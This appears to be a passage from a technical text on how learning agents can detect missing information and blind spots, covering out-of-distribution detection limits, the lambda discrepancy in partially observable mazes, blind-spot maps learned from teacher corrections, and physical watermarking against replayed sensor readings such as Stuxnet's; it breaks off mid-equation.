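In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang and Li (2024) derived a necessary condition for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection to be learnable and proved that it cannot be learned in several settings. They also found necessary and sufficient conditions for learnability in some practical ones.

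Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of learnability. In the stronger kind, a number of examples fixed in advance is enough to reach a chosen accuracy, whatever the true distributions are. In the weaker kind, the algorithm eventually has enough examples and stops, but nobody can set an upper limit on that number in advance. The table lists their main results for data in several dimensions.

| Assumption | Method that works | Number of examples fixed in advance? |
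|---|---|---|
| Normal and abnormal data do not overlap | None in general | No |
| A gap of at least a known width separates them | Accept anything closer to a normal example than that width | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum size |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one of them changes smoothly, within known limits | Accept small zones around normal examples, or areas where normal data are dense | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum size |
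| They do not overlap, and the normal data have a density and fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) | Accept everything that lies between normal examples | No |

Without smoothness or a gap between normal and abnormal cases, an abnormal case can lie arbitrarily close to normal ones. If a share α of cases is abnormal, any learning method has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) on some distributions. When α is 2%, this bound is 1.96%, barely below the 2% error from never raising an alarm.

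The number of examples needed can be impractically large even when it is fixed in advance. Suppose the normal readings fill an eight-dimensional cube whose sides are ten times as long as the gap. Covering the cube with zones around the examples would take more than 20 million examples, but 30 lander runs supply at most 15,000 readings. In practice, far fewer examples may be needed, because a trained lander's readings stay within a small part of that space.

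How much normal and abnormal data overlap also depends on the detector's input. Individual delayed readings overlap almost completely with normal ones, so no amount of training on single readings can separate them. Sequences that include the agent's actions overlap less, so choosing the right input can matter more than choosing the right detector.

Defenders of OOD detection can reply that impossibility theorems describe the worst case. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may work reasonably well because real data and common benchmarks have helpful properties, such as a gap. Li and colleagues accept that training on many classes generally helps, and that a network can learn an "anything else" class if the examples of that class are representative of the inputs it will receive later.

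But in their own test, a network learned keyboards and porcupines as its known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar but failed on hamsters and mice, which resembled the known classes more than the "anything else" examples.

The defense is stronger for a machine with known sensors and controls, because its engineers can list many ways a reading might freeze, drift or arrive late, and test a detector on each. The lander results support using several detectors, since window statistics caught noise almost immediately and PEDM ranked changes in movement better. However, each additional detector adds false alarms.

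## A maze in which value estimates reveal missing information

The lander's detectors used only readings and actions. An agent that learns by trial and error also receives rewards, which it can use to discover that its observations omit something, even when every observation is familiar and it has no list of possible hidden states.

Lonnie Chrisman called this problem "perceptual aliasing" in the title of a 1992 paper and used a small state machine as the agent's memory. Long-Ji Lin and Tom Mitchell used recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next, and Andrew McCallum organized the agent's history as a tree. A method from 2024 also tests whether the agent needs memory by comparing two estimates of future reward, which match if the observations are sufficient and usually differ if they are not.

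### Two ways to estimate a value

The *value* of an observation is the total reward an agent can expect after it, given the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions). After each episode ends, *Monte Carlo* estimation adds up the rewards that followed each observation, then averages these totals over many episodes.

*Temporal-difference* (TD) learning updates the estimate after every step. If observation o leads to reward r and then to observation o′, the agent moves its estimate V(o) a little toward r plus its estimate for o′:

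V(o) ← V(o) + α [r + γV(o′) − V(o)]

α is a small step size, and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent doesn't have to wait for the final outcome, and its estimates usually fluctuate less. But the update uses the same V(o′) however the agent reached o′, so it relies on the current observation containing everything relevant about the past.

### The T-maze

In 2001 Bram Bakker used a T-shaped maze to test the memory of a neural network. The agent starts on a blue or red square with equal probability, walks down a corridor, and turns up or down at a junction. The reward is up if the starting square is blue and down if it is red. The corridor and the junction look the same in both cases.

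Suppose the correct turn earns a reward of 1, the wrong turn earns 0, and rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). Suppose also that the agent goes up two-thirds of the time, regardless of the starting color.

| Observation | Monte Carlo value | One-step TD value |
|---|---|---|
| Blue start | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Red start | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Corridor | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Junction | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Monte Carlo estimation connects each starting color directly with the outcome. The agent is right two times in three after a blue start and one time in three after a red start. One-step learning first values the junction at ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/3 = 1/2, because half the visits follow each color. That value then passes back to the corridor, and from there to both starts. Both colors end up with the same value because every update passes through squares where the two cases look alike.

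Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, proposed this difference as a sign of missing information. The name refers to TD(λ), a family of methods between the two extremes. TD(λ) averages estimates that look one step ahead, two steps ahead, and so on, and gives the n-step estimate a weight of (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹. One-step learning corresponds to λ = 0 and Monte Carlo to λ = 1. The *lambda discrepancy* between two settings λ₁ and λ₂ is

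Λ = √E[(Q₁(o, a) − Q₂(o, a))²],

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the two estimates of the value of taking action a after observation o, and E is the average over the observations and actions that occur under the policy.

The two settings of λ must be far enough apart. If the reward comes N steps after the start, TD(λ) values the blue square at 1/2 + λᴺ⁻¹/6. With a corridor of five squares, N is 7, so the value is 0.62 for λ = 0.95 but only 0.503 for λ = 0.5, which is hard to distinguish from the 0.5 that one-step learning gives. With a corridor of 100 squares, even λ = 0.95 gives 0.501. Only values of λ very close to 1 can connect an observation with a consequence that far away.

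An agent also needs enough experience to detect missing information. In the T-maze, the gap of 1/6 at the blue start reaches twice the standard error of the Monte Carlo average after 32 blue starts. Random errors can produce a gap even where no information is missing, because they make the two estimates differ and the squared differences cannot cancel out. A small measured discrepancy is therefore weak evidence that information is missing.

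### Two theorems and a counterexample

Allen and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is zero for every policy if each observation can come from only one state. Their proof uses what they call a state confusion matrix:

C(s, s′) = Σ P(o | s) P(s′ | o), summed over all observations o.

This is the probability of guessing state s′ from the current observation alone when the true state is s. At the junction of the T-maze, each of the two states is mistaken for the other with probability 1/2. One-step learning in effect replaces the true state with such a guess at every step, while Monte Carlo estimation uses the true sequence of states to the end of the episode. If no two states share an observation, the guess is always right, so λ makes no difference.

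The paper's other theorem shows that if any policy produces a non-zero discrepancy for two given settings of λ, then almost every policy does. In the T-maze, an agent that goes up with probability p has Monte Carlo values of p and 1 − p at the two starts, and one-step values of 1/2. The gap between the two estimates vanishes only if p is exactly 1/2, which is almost never true of a policy chosen at random. But the gap can be small. With p = 0.51 it is 0.01, and the agent would need about 10,000 blue starts for the gap to reach twice the standard error.

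In some tasks with hidden states, no policy produces a gap between Monte Carlo and one-step value estimates. Allen and colleagues built one called Parity Check. The agent sees red or blue, then pink or cyan, and then a white junction where it must turn up or down. Up is correct if the colors belong to the same family (red and pink, or blue and cyan), and all four combinations are equally likely. If a correct turn gives a reward of 1 and a wrong turn gives -1, every observation has an average value of 0, because each color is equally likely to be part of a match or a mismatch. The two estimates therefore agree, even though the agent needs to remember both colors to choose correctly.

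The remedy is to give the agent a small random memory and compare the two value estimates again. If the memory happens to store the first color, the agent can tell pink after red from pink after blue. If it goes up two times in three, the Monte Carlo values of these two states are 1/3 and −1/3. At the junction the memory contains only the first color, so the value there is still 0, and one-step learning passes this 0 back to both pink states, creating a gap between the estimates. In the researchers' tests, almost any random one-bit memory produced a gap, and so did small changes to the task, such as unequal starting probabilities. If the original observations had been sufficient, adding memory would not have created a gap.

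### Learning what to remember

A discrepancy shows that memory might help, but not what to store. Allen and colleagues therefore adjusted the memory to make the discrepancy smaller. In the T-maze, one bit that stores the starting color is enough to eliminate it. The junction after blue and the junction after red become different observations, and one-step learning gives them values of 2/3 and 1/3. The agent can then learn to turn the correct way.

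On a set of small standard problems, the researchers generated 100 random policies and chose the one with the largest discrepancy. They trained a memory to reduce that discrepancy, then trained a new policy that used the memory, which improved performance. On Parity Check, training did better than random turns with the learned memory but not without memory.

For larger tasks, they used a recurrent network with two value estimates and added the squared difference between the estimates to the quantity that training minimizes. The network also had to predict rewards accurately with both estimates, because it could otherwise make the difference zero by ignoring the starting color.

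They tested it on four tasks:

- In Battleship, the agent fires at hidden ships on a 10 × 10 grid and learns only whether its last shot hit.
- In a version of PacMan, it senses only nearby walls, food and ghosts.
- In two sizes of RockSample, a rover checks rocks with a sensor that gets less reliable with distance, and must collect only the good ones.

Across 30 runs per method, the network with the added objective learned faster than the same kind of network without it and finished with higher rewards in all four tasks. In the larger RockSample, the ordinary networks quickly learned to leave the area for a sure reward of 10 and never improved on that. The theorems apply only to value estimates that have finished learning, so they do not fully explain why the objective helped during training.

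A later study by a group that includes three of the same researchers raises doubts about the explanation. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares the method with an ordinary recurrent network and a transformer on 11 tasks. All three methods did better than agents without memory and worse than agents that received more information about the state.

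But in five of the 11 tasks, including the larger RockSample, the best-performing version of the discrepancy method used the same λ for both estimates. Two estimates with the same λ have the same target, so a difference between them is not evidence of missing information. Any benefit in those tasks must have another cause. Perhaps training two estimates to agree makes learning steadier. Chance may also have influenced the choice of λ, because the researchers tested each setting on only three to ten runs.

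Improvement after adding memory does not prove that information was missing, either. On two simulated walking robots, Tao and colleagues found that a recurrent network that received only positions outperformed a memoryless network that received the full state. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) therefore separates the performance lost by having to infer the state from a memory network's other effects on performance.

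### When one-step learning makes matters worse

The error of one-step learning is a useful signal in the T-maze, but it can also lead an agent to a bad policy. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) analyzes a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The agent tries to keep one quantity near zero with little effort, while a second quantity that it cannot observe keeps pushing the first.

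The best policy without memory performs only 10.4% worse than the best possible controller, but one-step learning does not converge to it. On average, the hidden quantity restores whatever movement the agent's control removes, so large deviations seem to persist. Because the value estimate cannot account for the hidden quantity, it exaggerates how much worse large deviations are than small ones by a factor of 15. The agent therefore corrects far too strongly, and its average update is zero only at a policy that performs 35% worse than the best one without memory.

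In Gözel's experiments with neural networks, looking further ahead before relying on the value estimate corrected the problem. Adding memory did not, though Gözel does not conclude that memory is useless in general. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) describes a related error. An agent that learns values from a limited window of recent history learns those of an approximate model, which can differ from the values of the real environment.

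### Other signals of missing information

An agent can also look for missing information without using rewards, by testing whether its history helps to predict the next observation. Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, predicts the next observation from the current observation and action, then checks whether adding the two previous steps reduces the remaining error. If the error falls from 10 to 8, the score is 0.2.

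Mysore added noise to trained agents' observations in 16 combinations of task and learning algorithm, with part of each error carrying over to the next step. As more of the error carried over, the score rose in seven combinations but fell in eight. In tasks with few variables, the model meant to use only the present absorbed much of the signal. In a separate test on a balancing pole, the score correctly indicated that information was missing, and a policy that used past observations recovered all the lost performance.

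The lambda discrepancy and Mysore's score detect different kinds of missing information. In the T-maze, the starting color affects the reward but no later observation, so Mysore's score cannot detect that the agent needs to remember it. If a hidden variable affects later observations but never the reward, the lambda discrepancy is zero and Mysore's score can be positive.

Rewards can also be too weak a signal to teach an agent what to remember. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) trained recurrent networks on tasks with a hidden state that changed from step to step. In simple tasks, the networks learned to track the state from reward alone, but in a harder task they learned little this way. The researchers then added an observation that identified the state 10% of the time and trained the network to predict it. A measure of how well the network tracked the state rose from 0.14 to 0.47,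 but adding the observation without the prediction task was enough to raise it to 0.38.

### What the discrepancy can say about danger

The lambda discrepancy does not measure danger, since the T-maze contains none and still produces a gap. A gap can even come from information that would not change the agent's behavior. Suppose the T-maze has two corridor squares, γ = 0.9, and the agent turns up half the time. The starting color no longer causes a gap, but the corridor does, with a Monte Carlo value of about 0.43 and a one-step value of about 0.41. The agent cannot tell how far it is from the junction, but it should keep walking in either case.

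Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, prove that hidden information costs nothing as long as some action is best in every state that the history allows. For a choice between two actions, let δ be the cost of one minus the cost of the other in the true state. The average loss from not knowing the state is then

D = ½ (E|δ| − |E δ|).

In the corridor, δ always has the same sign, so D is 0. In the first section's example, an undetected danger was present in 2% of cases. Going ahead cost 1,000 in those cases, and stopping always cost 5. Going ahead therefore costs 995 more than stopping in the dangerous cases and 5 less in the safe ones. This makes E|δ| 24.8 and E δ 15, so D is 4.90, the value of a perfect test in that example. Calculating D requires knowing the possible states and their costs, but calculating the lambda discrepancy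 does not. A more practical check is to train policies with and without memory and compare their performance. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) applies this check to teams of agents.

A serious danger may also produce no gap. Suppose the danger in the 2% example strikes independently each time, so nothing the agent saw earlier predicts it. Monte Carlo estimation and one-step learning then both value going ahead at −20. Allen and colleagues prove more generally that if states that look alike always occur in fixed proportions, the task is equivalent to one with no hidden state and some ordinary randomness. Memory cannot help the agent identify the dangerous cases, but the agent can still learn to stop, since stopping has a value of −5. It learns from its losses that the reading is risky, which an agent with only its sensor could not do.

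The agent cannot learn this if its reward never reflects the losses. Suppose a program decides which emergency patients to send home, and its reward depends only on what happens before they leave. The program earns the same reward for sending home a patient with undetected carbon monoxide poisoning as for sending home a healthy one, and both methods give the same values. More training on the same records would not change this, but a follow-up call a few days later could, if the program's reward depended on what the call found.

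The discrepancy is most useful when a warning comes first, ordinary observations follow, and the harm comes last. The Cruise accident had this structure, because the car had tracked the pedestrian before losing sight of them. Suppose that when the road around a stopped car looks clear, a pedestrian has just disappeared in front of it in one case out of 100. In those cases, driving off causes a loss of 1,000 half the time. A road that looks clear then has an average value of −5, so one-step learning also gives −5 to the last sighting of the pedestrian, while Monte Carlo estimation gives it −500. The gap of 495 would show that the sighting is worth remembering.

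But the agent can only discover this gap by driving off many times and sometimes hitting someone. Cruise's cars had too few real collisions to learn from. A simulator could supply more collisions, but only if its designers had thought to include people who end up underneath the car.

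## Learning where an agent is blind from a better-informed teacher

An agent that learns only from its own rewards has to cause some harm before it can learn to avoid it. A teacher who sees more of the world can object to a dangerous action earlier. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) were the first to pose the problem of identifying an agent's blind spots with such a teacher's help.

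The researchers' example is a driving program that learned in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road it cannot tell an ambulance from ordinary traffic, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. More practice in the simulator would not help, and if the program learned to pull over for everything that looks to it like an ambulance, it would pull over for ordinary vehicles too. The researchers therefore leave the agent's policy unchanged and train a separate map from each observation to the probability that it is a blind spot. When that probability is high, the agent asks for help.

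### One bad label is proof, but many good ones are not

Let π(o) be the agent's action after observation o. The teacher's verdict A(s, a) is 0 if action a is acceptable in state s and 1 if it is not. In these terms, the first section's definition of a blind spot is

A(s, π(o)) = 1 for at least one state s that produces o.

A single "unacceptable" label therefore proves that an observation is a blind spot, but an observation could still be one after any number of "acceptable" labels, because the agent may not yet have encountered the dangerous state.

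Suppose the danger is present one time in 50 when a certain observation occurs. The chance that 20 independent labels are all acceptable is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. It takes 149 labels to bring that chance below 5%. If the agent initially gave a 10% probability to a blind spot of this kind, 20 acceptable labels would lower it only to

0.10 × 0.67 / (0.10 × 0.67 + 0.90) ≈ 6.9%.

The probability of a blind spot differs from the probability of danger. If the danger occurs one time in 50 in a blind spot, a 6.9% chance of a blind spot means a 0.14% chance of danger, which is below the 0.5% threshold for stopping in the first section's example. MIT CSAIL's *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”*, a plain-language account of the research, notes that a situation can count as a blind spot even if the agent acts acceptably 90% of the time.

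### From labels to a map

The teacher can give *corrections*, watching the agent and stopping it before an unacceptable action. If the teacher does not step in, the agent records its action as acceptable. The teacher can also give *demonstrations*, performing the task while the agent compares each action with the one it would have chosen. A mismatch is weaker evidence than a correction, because both actions may be acceptable. In a third method, the teacher reviews the mismatches after a demonstration and says which of the agent's choices would have been unacceptable.

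Ramakrishnan and colleagues combine the labels using a method that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. The method starts with a guess about which observations are blind spots. It uses this guess to estimate the share of blind spots and how often blind spots and other observations each get an "unacceptable" label. It then uses those rates to revise the guess by Bayes' rule, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

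Suppose the method estimates that 10% of observations are blind spots, and that the teacher and agent act differently 60% of the time at blind spots and 20% of the time elsewhere. If their actions differ in two of five demonstrations at an observation, it has an 11% probability of being a blind spot. If they differ in four, the probability is 82%. When the teacher gives corrections instead, the researchers set the rate of "unacceptable" labels at safe observations to zero, so one correction raises the probability to 100%.

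The method underestimates rare dangers because it assumes the same rate of "unacceptable" labels for all blind spots. If a typical blind spot gets an "unacceptable" label 30% of the time, 20 "acceptable" labels reduce the estimated probability of a blind spot from 10% to less than 0.01%. For the danger that occurs one time in 50, the correct probability was 6.9%.

The researchers then train a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict blind spots among unlabeled observations. Because blind spots are rare, a classifier could be right most of the time by labeling everything safe, so the researchers repeat the blind-spot examples in the training data until the two classes are the same size. They set aside 30% of the data to choose the threshold above which the agent asks for help, so that the share of observations above it matches the estimated share of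 blind spots. This threshold does not depend on how serious a mistake would be, though they point out that a designer could lower it where mistakes are more serious.

### Bad fruit and copper pipes

The researchers tested the method on modified versions of two simple video games. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle under falling fruit. It observes only the paddle's horizontal position and the fruit's horizontal and vertical position. All the fruit was good during training, but in the test version some of the fruit on the right half of the screen is bad. The agent should move away from bad fruit and loses 100 points for being directly under it, but its observations don't distinguish bad fruit from good.

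In FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird through gaps between pipes. In training it learned to fly high and swoop down when a gap was low. In the test version some pipes are made of copper, and wind makes it dangerous to fly high near the low copper pipes, with a penalty of 100 points. The agent cannot observe what a pipe is made of.

The teacher was a program that had trained with the missing information. A strict version accepted only the best action, while a lenient one rejected only the more serious mistakes. The table shows the FlappyBird results with the lenient teacher.

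| How the agent learned when to ask | Reward | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | −316 | 0% |
| Demonstrations, with mismatches reviewed | −373 | 5% |
| Demonstrations, without review | −186 | 23% |
| Corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Always asks | 12.7 | 100% |

After training on corrections, the agent recovered 58% of the difference in score between never asking and always asking, with only 14% of the requests. But its score of −125 is still poor in a game where passing a pipe earns 10 points.

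The reviewed demonstrations did worst, although the review made the labels more accurate. Near a copper pipe, the teacher flies low from the start, while the agent would climb. The lenient teacher accepts the first part of the climb because it does little harm by itself. The map therefore marks the starting position as safe, and the agent climbs without asking. It ends up high, where the teacher never flew and the map has no labels. Without the review, the mismatch still counts as a warning, so the agent asks at the start and the teacher tells it to stay low.

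The simulated teacher contributes to the problem because it compares actions by the reward that would follow each one if the bird flew perfectly afterward. A good pilot could reverse the start of a climb, but this agent keeps climbing. The strict teacher rejects the climb immediately, and the reviewed demonstrations scored −151 with that teacher.

This explains why the review removed the benefit of the demonstrations, but not why the agent did worse than one that never asked. Perhaps a little help kept the bird in the game longer, so it collected more penalties.

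### Places the teacher does not go

Corrections also miss the worst states, because a good teacher stops the agent before it reaches them. In Catcher, an agent that started a game close to a bad fruit had no labels for that situation and had not learned to move away. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by using the corrections data to learn how each action changes the agent's observations. The method then predicts the next few observations the agent would have had without the correction, and marks those as unacceptable too.

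In Catcher, the resulting map worked about as well as one from an agent that had run into danger while the teacher only labeled its actions. The method also improved results in FlappyBird. However, it can mark safe observations as dangerous, which makes the agent ask for help more often than it needs to.

The same study found that a less than perfect teacher can give better data. A perfect Catcher player always agrees with the agent on the left half of the screen, where all the fruit is good. With that teacher, the Dawid–Skene method separated observations that never had a mismatch from all the others, rather than safe observations from blind spots. When the teacher instead chose at random among acceptable actions, mismatches occurred everywhere but were much more common at blind spots. The method's accuracy rose from 48% to 93%, and the classifier's AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.96.

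Yet the agent's reward fell from 45 to −10. The method had underestimated the share of blind spots and so set the threshold for asking too high. The agent asked 15% of the time instead of 29%, and its decisions about when to ask got worse even though the ranking of observations they were based on had improved. The researchers got better results when they set the threshold using labels from the perfect teacher, a third of the total, and trained the classifier on the rest, which came from the varied teacher.

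### Blind spots without a visible clue

A map of blind spots can generalize to new observations only if the blind spots correlate with something the agent can see. In Catcher, position predicts them because bad fruit falls only on the right. Ramakrishnan and colleagues state this correlation as an assumption and suggest that a car without an ambulance detector might still use a vehicle's size or color.

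Suppose 20 of 1,000 vehicles are ambulances, and 200 vehicles are large and white, including all the ambulances. A program that asks for help at every large white vehicle makes 200 requests and catches all 20 ambulances. If ambulances looked like a random sample of traffic, 200 requests would catch four on average. The total variation distance between observations with and without an ambulance would be zero, so no map could do better. Every type of vehicle would be a blind spot under the formal definition, and the program would have to ask every time or risk missing ambulances.

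The assumption is easier to meet when the agent's sensors register the relevant feature but the agent has learned to ignore it. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) studied this case in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*. They predict a person's actions from everything the agent can sense, then keep only the features that improve the prediction beyond those the agent already uses. If one of these features is present and the agent acts differently from the person, they count the situation as a likely blind spot.

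In their driving game, the agent had trained without ambulances and with only green trees, but the test had red trees. When the researchers skipped feature selection, the map linked red trees to danger. Since red trees were everywhere, the agent always handed over control. An alarm for unfamiliar data would have the same problem. With feature selection and enough demonstrations, the method performed about as well as the best possible rule for handing over control.

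A weak clue gives only partial protection. The researchers point out that if a feature detects 30% of ambulances, the agent can learn to hand over control in those cases. It would still miss 14 of the 20 ambulances in the example above. They did not test how quickly performance falls as the clue gets weaker.

### A teacher with blind spots

The 2019 study also dropped the assumption that the teacher is always right. In the driving game, the simulated human could handle ambulances but not trucks, and the agent could handle trucks but not ambulances. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained a map of blind spots for each and gave control to whichever was less likely to have a blind spot.

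This works only if the agent and the human have different weaknesses. The method divides the world into situations that both can handle, those where only the agent is blind, and those where only the human is blind. These three shares add up to 1, so situations where both are blind are left out, as the researchers acknowledge. If the two maps gave an 80% probability that one was blind and a 90% probability that the other was, the rule would still choose the agent or the human to drive, although stopping might be better.

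The labels also mislead when the teacher shares the agent's blindness. If the danger is present one time in 50 and the teacher notices it only half the time, the agent needs 299 "acceptable" labels, instead of 149, before the chance of missing the problem falls below 5%. If the teacher never notices, every label is "acceptable" and each one raises the map's confidence that the situation is safe. This would happen if a person labeled foggy road scenes using only the images from the car's own cameras. The Texas City refinery had likewise treated overfilled start-ups as normal.

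*Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) makes the more realistic assumption that neither the person nor the robot observes the full state. Each has separate observations and uses them to estimate what matters for the task. But comparing their observations cannot reveal a danger that affects neither set.

### Working out what someone cannot see

A map shows where an agent makes mistacks, but not which missing feature causes them.

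 Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, infer the missing features from a record of someone's actions. The observer in their model knows the true state and the best policy, and considers two explanations for each error: the actor could not see some feature, or the actor slipped. In simplified form, the calculation is

P(b, η | D) ∝ P(b) P(η) Π P(aᵢ | sᵢ, b, η).

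Here b lists the features the actor cannot see, η is the rate of random errors, and D is the record of states sᵢ and actions aᵢ. The product covers every recorded action.

Blindness and carelessness produce different patterns of error. Suppose an actor should collect green objects and avoid red ones, and it handles ten green objects correctly and ten red ones wrongly. If it made random errors half the time, this exact pattern would have a probability of about one in a million. We would expect the pattern from an actor that cannot see color and assumes that everything is green.

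The researchers tested this with a color-blind agent that also made random moves 10% of the time. After 100 observed actions, the model assigned a 70% probability to the correct answer, that the agent could see an object's position but not its color. It greatly overestimated the rate of random moves, at 40%. Including that rate in the model was still useful, because when the agent made more random moves, a model that allowed for almost none attributed them to extra blind spots.

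In a second test, people memorized three recipes and prepared 25 dishes in a mock kitchen where they could not tell the salt from the sugar. About 24% of their actions were errors, but only 7 percentage points came from confusing salt and sugar. The model identified exactly the right pair of ingredients about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a random guess. Separating these errors from the rest matters because a label on the jar fixes them, while practice or reminders may fix the others.

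### Adding a missing variable

Once an agent knows that something is missing, it can ask what. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) describes an agent that starts without some of the variables and actions it needs. In one example, a program with no variable for a particular gene prescribes a drug until a pharmacologist objects that the patient carries the gene, which makes the drug harmful.

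In their method, an expert occasionally says a different action would have been better in the last step. The agent applies this advice to every state that looks the same to it. The method assumes the expert is never wrong, so if the expert later gives the opposite advice in a state that looks identical, the agent infers that it is missing a variable. It asks which variable differed between the two occasions, and the expert names one. The agent also asks for a missing variable when no reward function over the variables it knows can explain the rewards it has received.

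The agent has no past measurements of the new variable, but it does not have to start again. Suppose it gave an 80% probability to the hypothesis that getting wet depends only on rain. When it learns about umbrellas, it moves a tenth of that probability to a new hypothesis that getting wet depends on both rain and umbrellas. This leaves the first hypothesis at 72% and the second at 8%, and new experience can change these probabilities.

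In one test, a robot that had to fetch coffee initially knew one of six variables and one of four actions. In another, an agent that assembled products in a factory initially knew one of 14 variables and four of 14 actions. Both agents learned near-optimal behavior, and did so faster when they kept what they had learned before each discovery. With a more tolerant expert, the coffee robot typically never learned that it could take an umbrella, because getting wet reduced its rewards too little for the expert to mention it. The expert could likewise fail to mention a rare danger that had not yet reduced the agent's rewards.

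The method also assumes that the agent can measure a variable as soon as it knows about it. Telling a program about carbon monoxide does not enable a two-wavelength oximeter to detect it, but the program could then request a blood test, which it had no reason to do before. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018), an earlier study of the same problem, likewise relies on an expert whose advice is always sincere and competent.

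### Teachers who know too much

An agent that copies a better-informed teacher in every situation can learn the wrong behavior. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) notes that two states may look the same to the student but require different actions from the teacher. In the tiger puzzle from the first section, a teacher who can see the tiger opens the correct door immediately. A student who copies this behavior without seeing the tiger opens each door half the time and never learns to listen, because the teacher never needed to.

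Researchers call the resulting loss the imitation gap. One remedy is to give the teacher less information. *Racing the Clock* (2026), a study of robots that search for objects, compares students taught by a planner that knows where everything is with students taught by one that has to search room by room. The second planner can demonstrate how to search, which the first never needs to do. An agent with a blind-spot map avoids the imitation gap differently, by requesting an action from the teacher when it needs one.

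### When to ask

Constantly asking the teacher for help would defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning methods, describes a system called ThriftyDAgger that asks for help when a state is novel or when it estimates a low chance of completing the task from that state. It treats a state as novel when several trained policies disagree. An ambulance that looks like an ordinary van to the agent triggers neither request if the policies agree and the agent has never failed in that situation. A blind-spot map could trigger a request because it includes the teacher's earlier objections.

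A person's help also varies in quality. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a tunnel-exploring robot to decide when to ask for help by considering both how well it would do alone and how much a human operator would help. The robot bases this decision on the last 100 time steps, so it can recognize that its progress is slowing. It learned from 134 simulated missions, in which the researchers measured how much new area it explored after each intervention. In simulations and a study with a physical robot, it explored more efficiently and sent fewer unnecessary alerts. It also gave novice operators more support without making experts less effective.

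This robot learns to recognize trouble that shows up in its own measurements. Its reward depends on the area it explores and the results of its alerts, so it has little reason to alert an operator when it is making good progress toward a hidden drop. Operators' past interventions could teach it about such drops only if the reward also counted the damage those interventions prevented.

Theoretical work on catastrophes uses a stricter goal than good average performance. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent tries to maximize its chance of avoiding catastrophe over its whole lifetime, which is the product of its chances at each step. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The paper's agent never observes these probabilities. It learns only from a mentor's answers and aims to avoid catastrophe nearly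 as well as the mentor does, which does not protect it from dangers the mentor cannot see either.

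## Test signals that expose a frozen or repeated sensor reading

When no teacher is available, an agent can sometimes expose a hidden danger by acting and checking whether its readings respond. This works well when a sensor delivers old readings, which can look normal.

Stuxnet, a computer program that sabotaged a uranium enrichment plant, ran the plant's centrifuges so fast that they broke apart. According to *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016), the program recorded the plant's sensor values for 21 seconds before each attack and replayed them in a loop to keep the alarm software and the staff from detecting the attack. In CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, Bruno Sinopoli, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, compares such attacks to intruders replaying security-camera footage. Sensor readings can also repeat without an attacker, for instance if a camera's software gets stuck and keeps sending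 stored images.

### Why replayed readings pass the usual check

In 2009 Yilin Mo and Sinopoli worked out when a standard check on residuals fails to detect replayed readings. *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, by Liu, Mo and Johansson, summarizes the analysis. The controller predicts each reading and corrects its estimate of the state by part of the residual, the difference between the reading it receives and the prediction. It then chooses a command based on the corrected estimate. An alarm sounds if the sum of the recent squared residuals exceeds a threshold.

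During a replay, the controller corrects its estimate toward the recorded readings and soon sends nearly the same commands as it did during the recording. Because the recorded readings show the system responding to those commands, the predictions match the readings, whatever the real machine is doing.

Let d(t) be the difference between the controller's current prediction of the state and the one it made at the same point in the recording. The controller computes both from the same readings by the same rule, so the readings cancel out:

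d(t+1) = (A + BL)(I − KC) d(t)

A describes how the state changes by itself, B how commands affect it, and C how the sensors measure it. L turns the estimate into a command, K sets the size of the correction, and I is the identity matrix. In a system with one state variable, suppose A + BL is 0.5 and KC is 0.6. Each step then multiplies the difference by 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2, so a difference of 10 falls to 2, then 0.4, then 0.08. After that, the residuals are almost the same as those of the recording, and the detection rate falls to the false-alarm rate.

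If the product (A + BL)(I − KC) is unstable, the difference grows instead and the detection rate approaches 100%. But this cannot happen in a one-variable system with the standard optimal controller and estimator, because both factors are then less than 1 in absolute value. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) calls the usual check "completely useless" against replays when the product is stable.

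### Adding a small random input

Mo and Sinopoli detect recorded readings by adding a small random input to each command, a method now known as *physical watermarking*. The controller has access to this input, but an attacker does not. Recorded readings differ from genuine ones because they show the effect of an earlier input instead of the current one.

A one-step example shows how this works. Let the next reading be

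y(t+1) = a y(t) + u(t) + e(t) + w(t),

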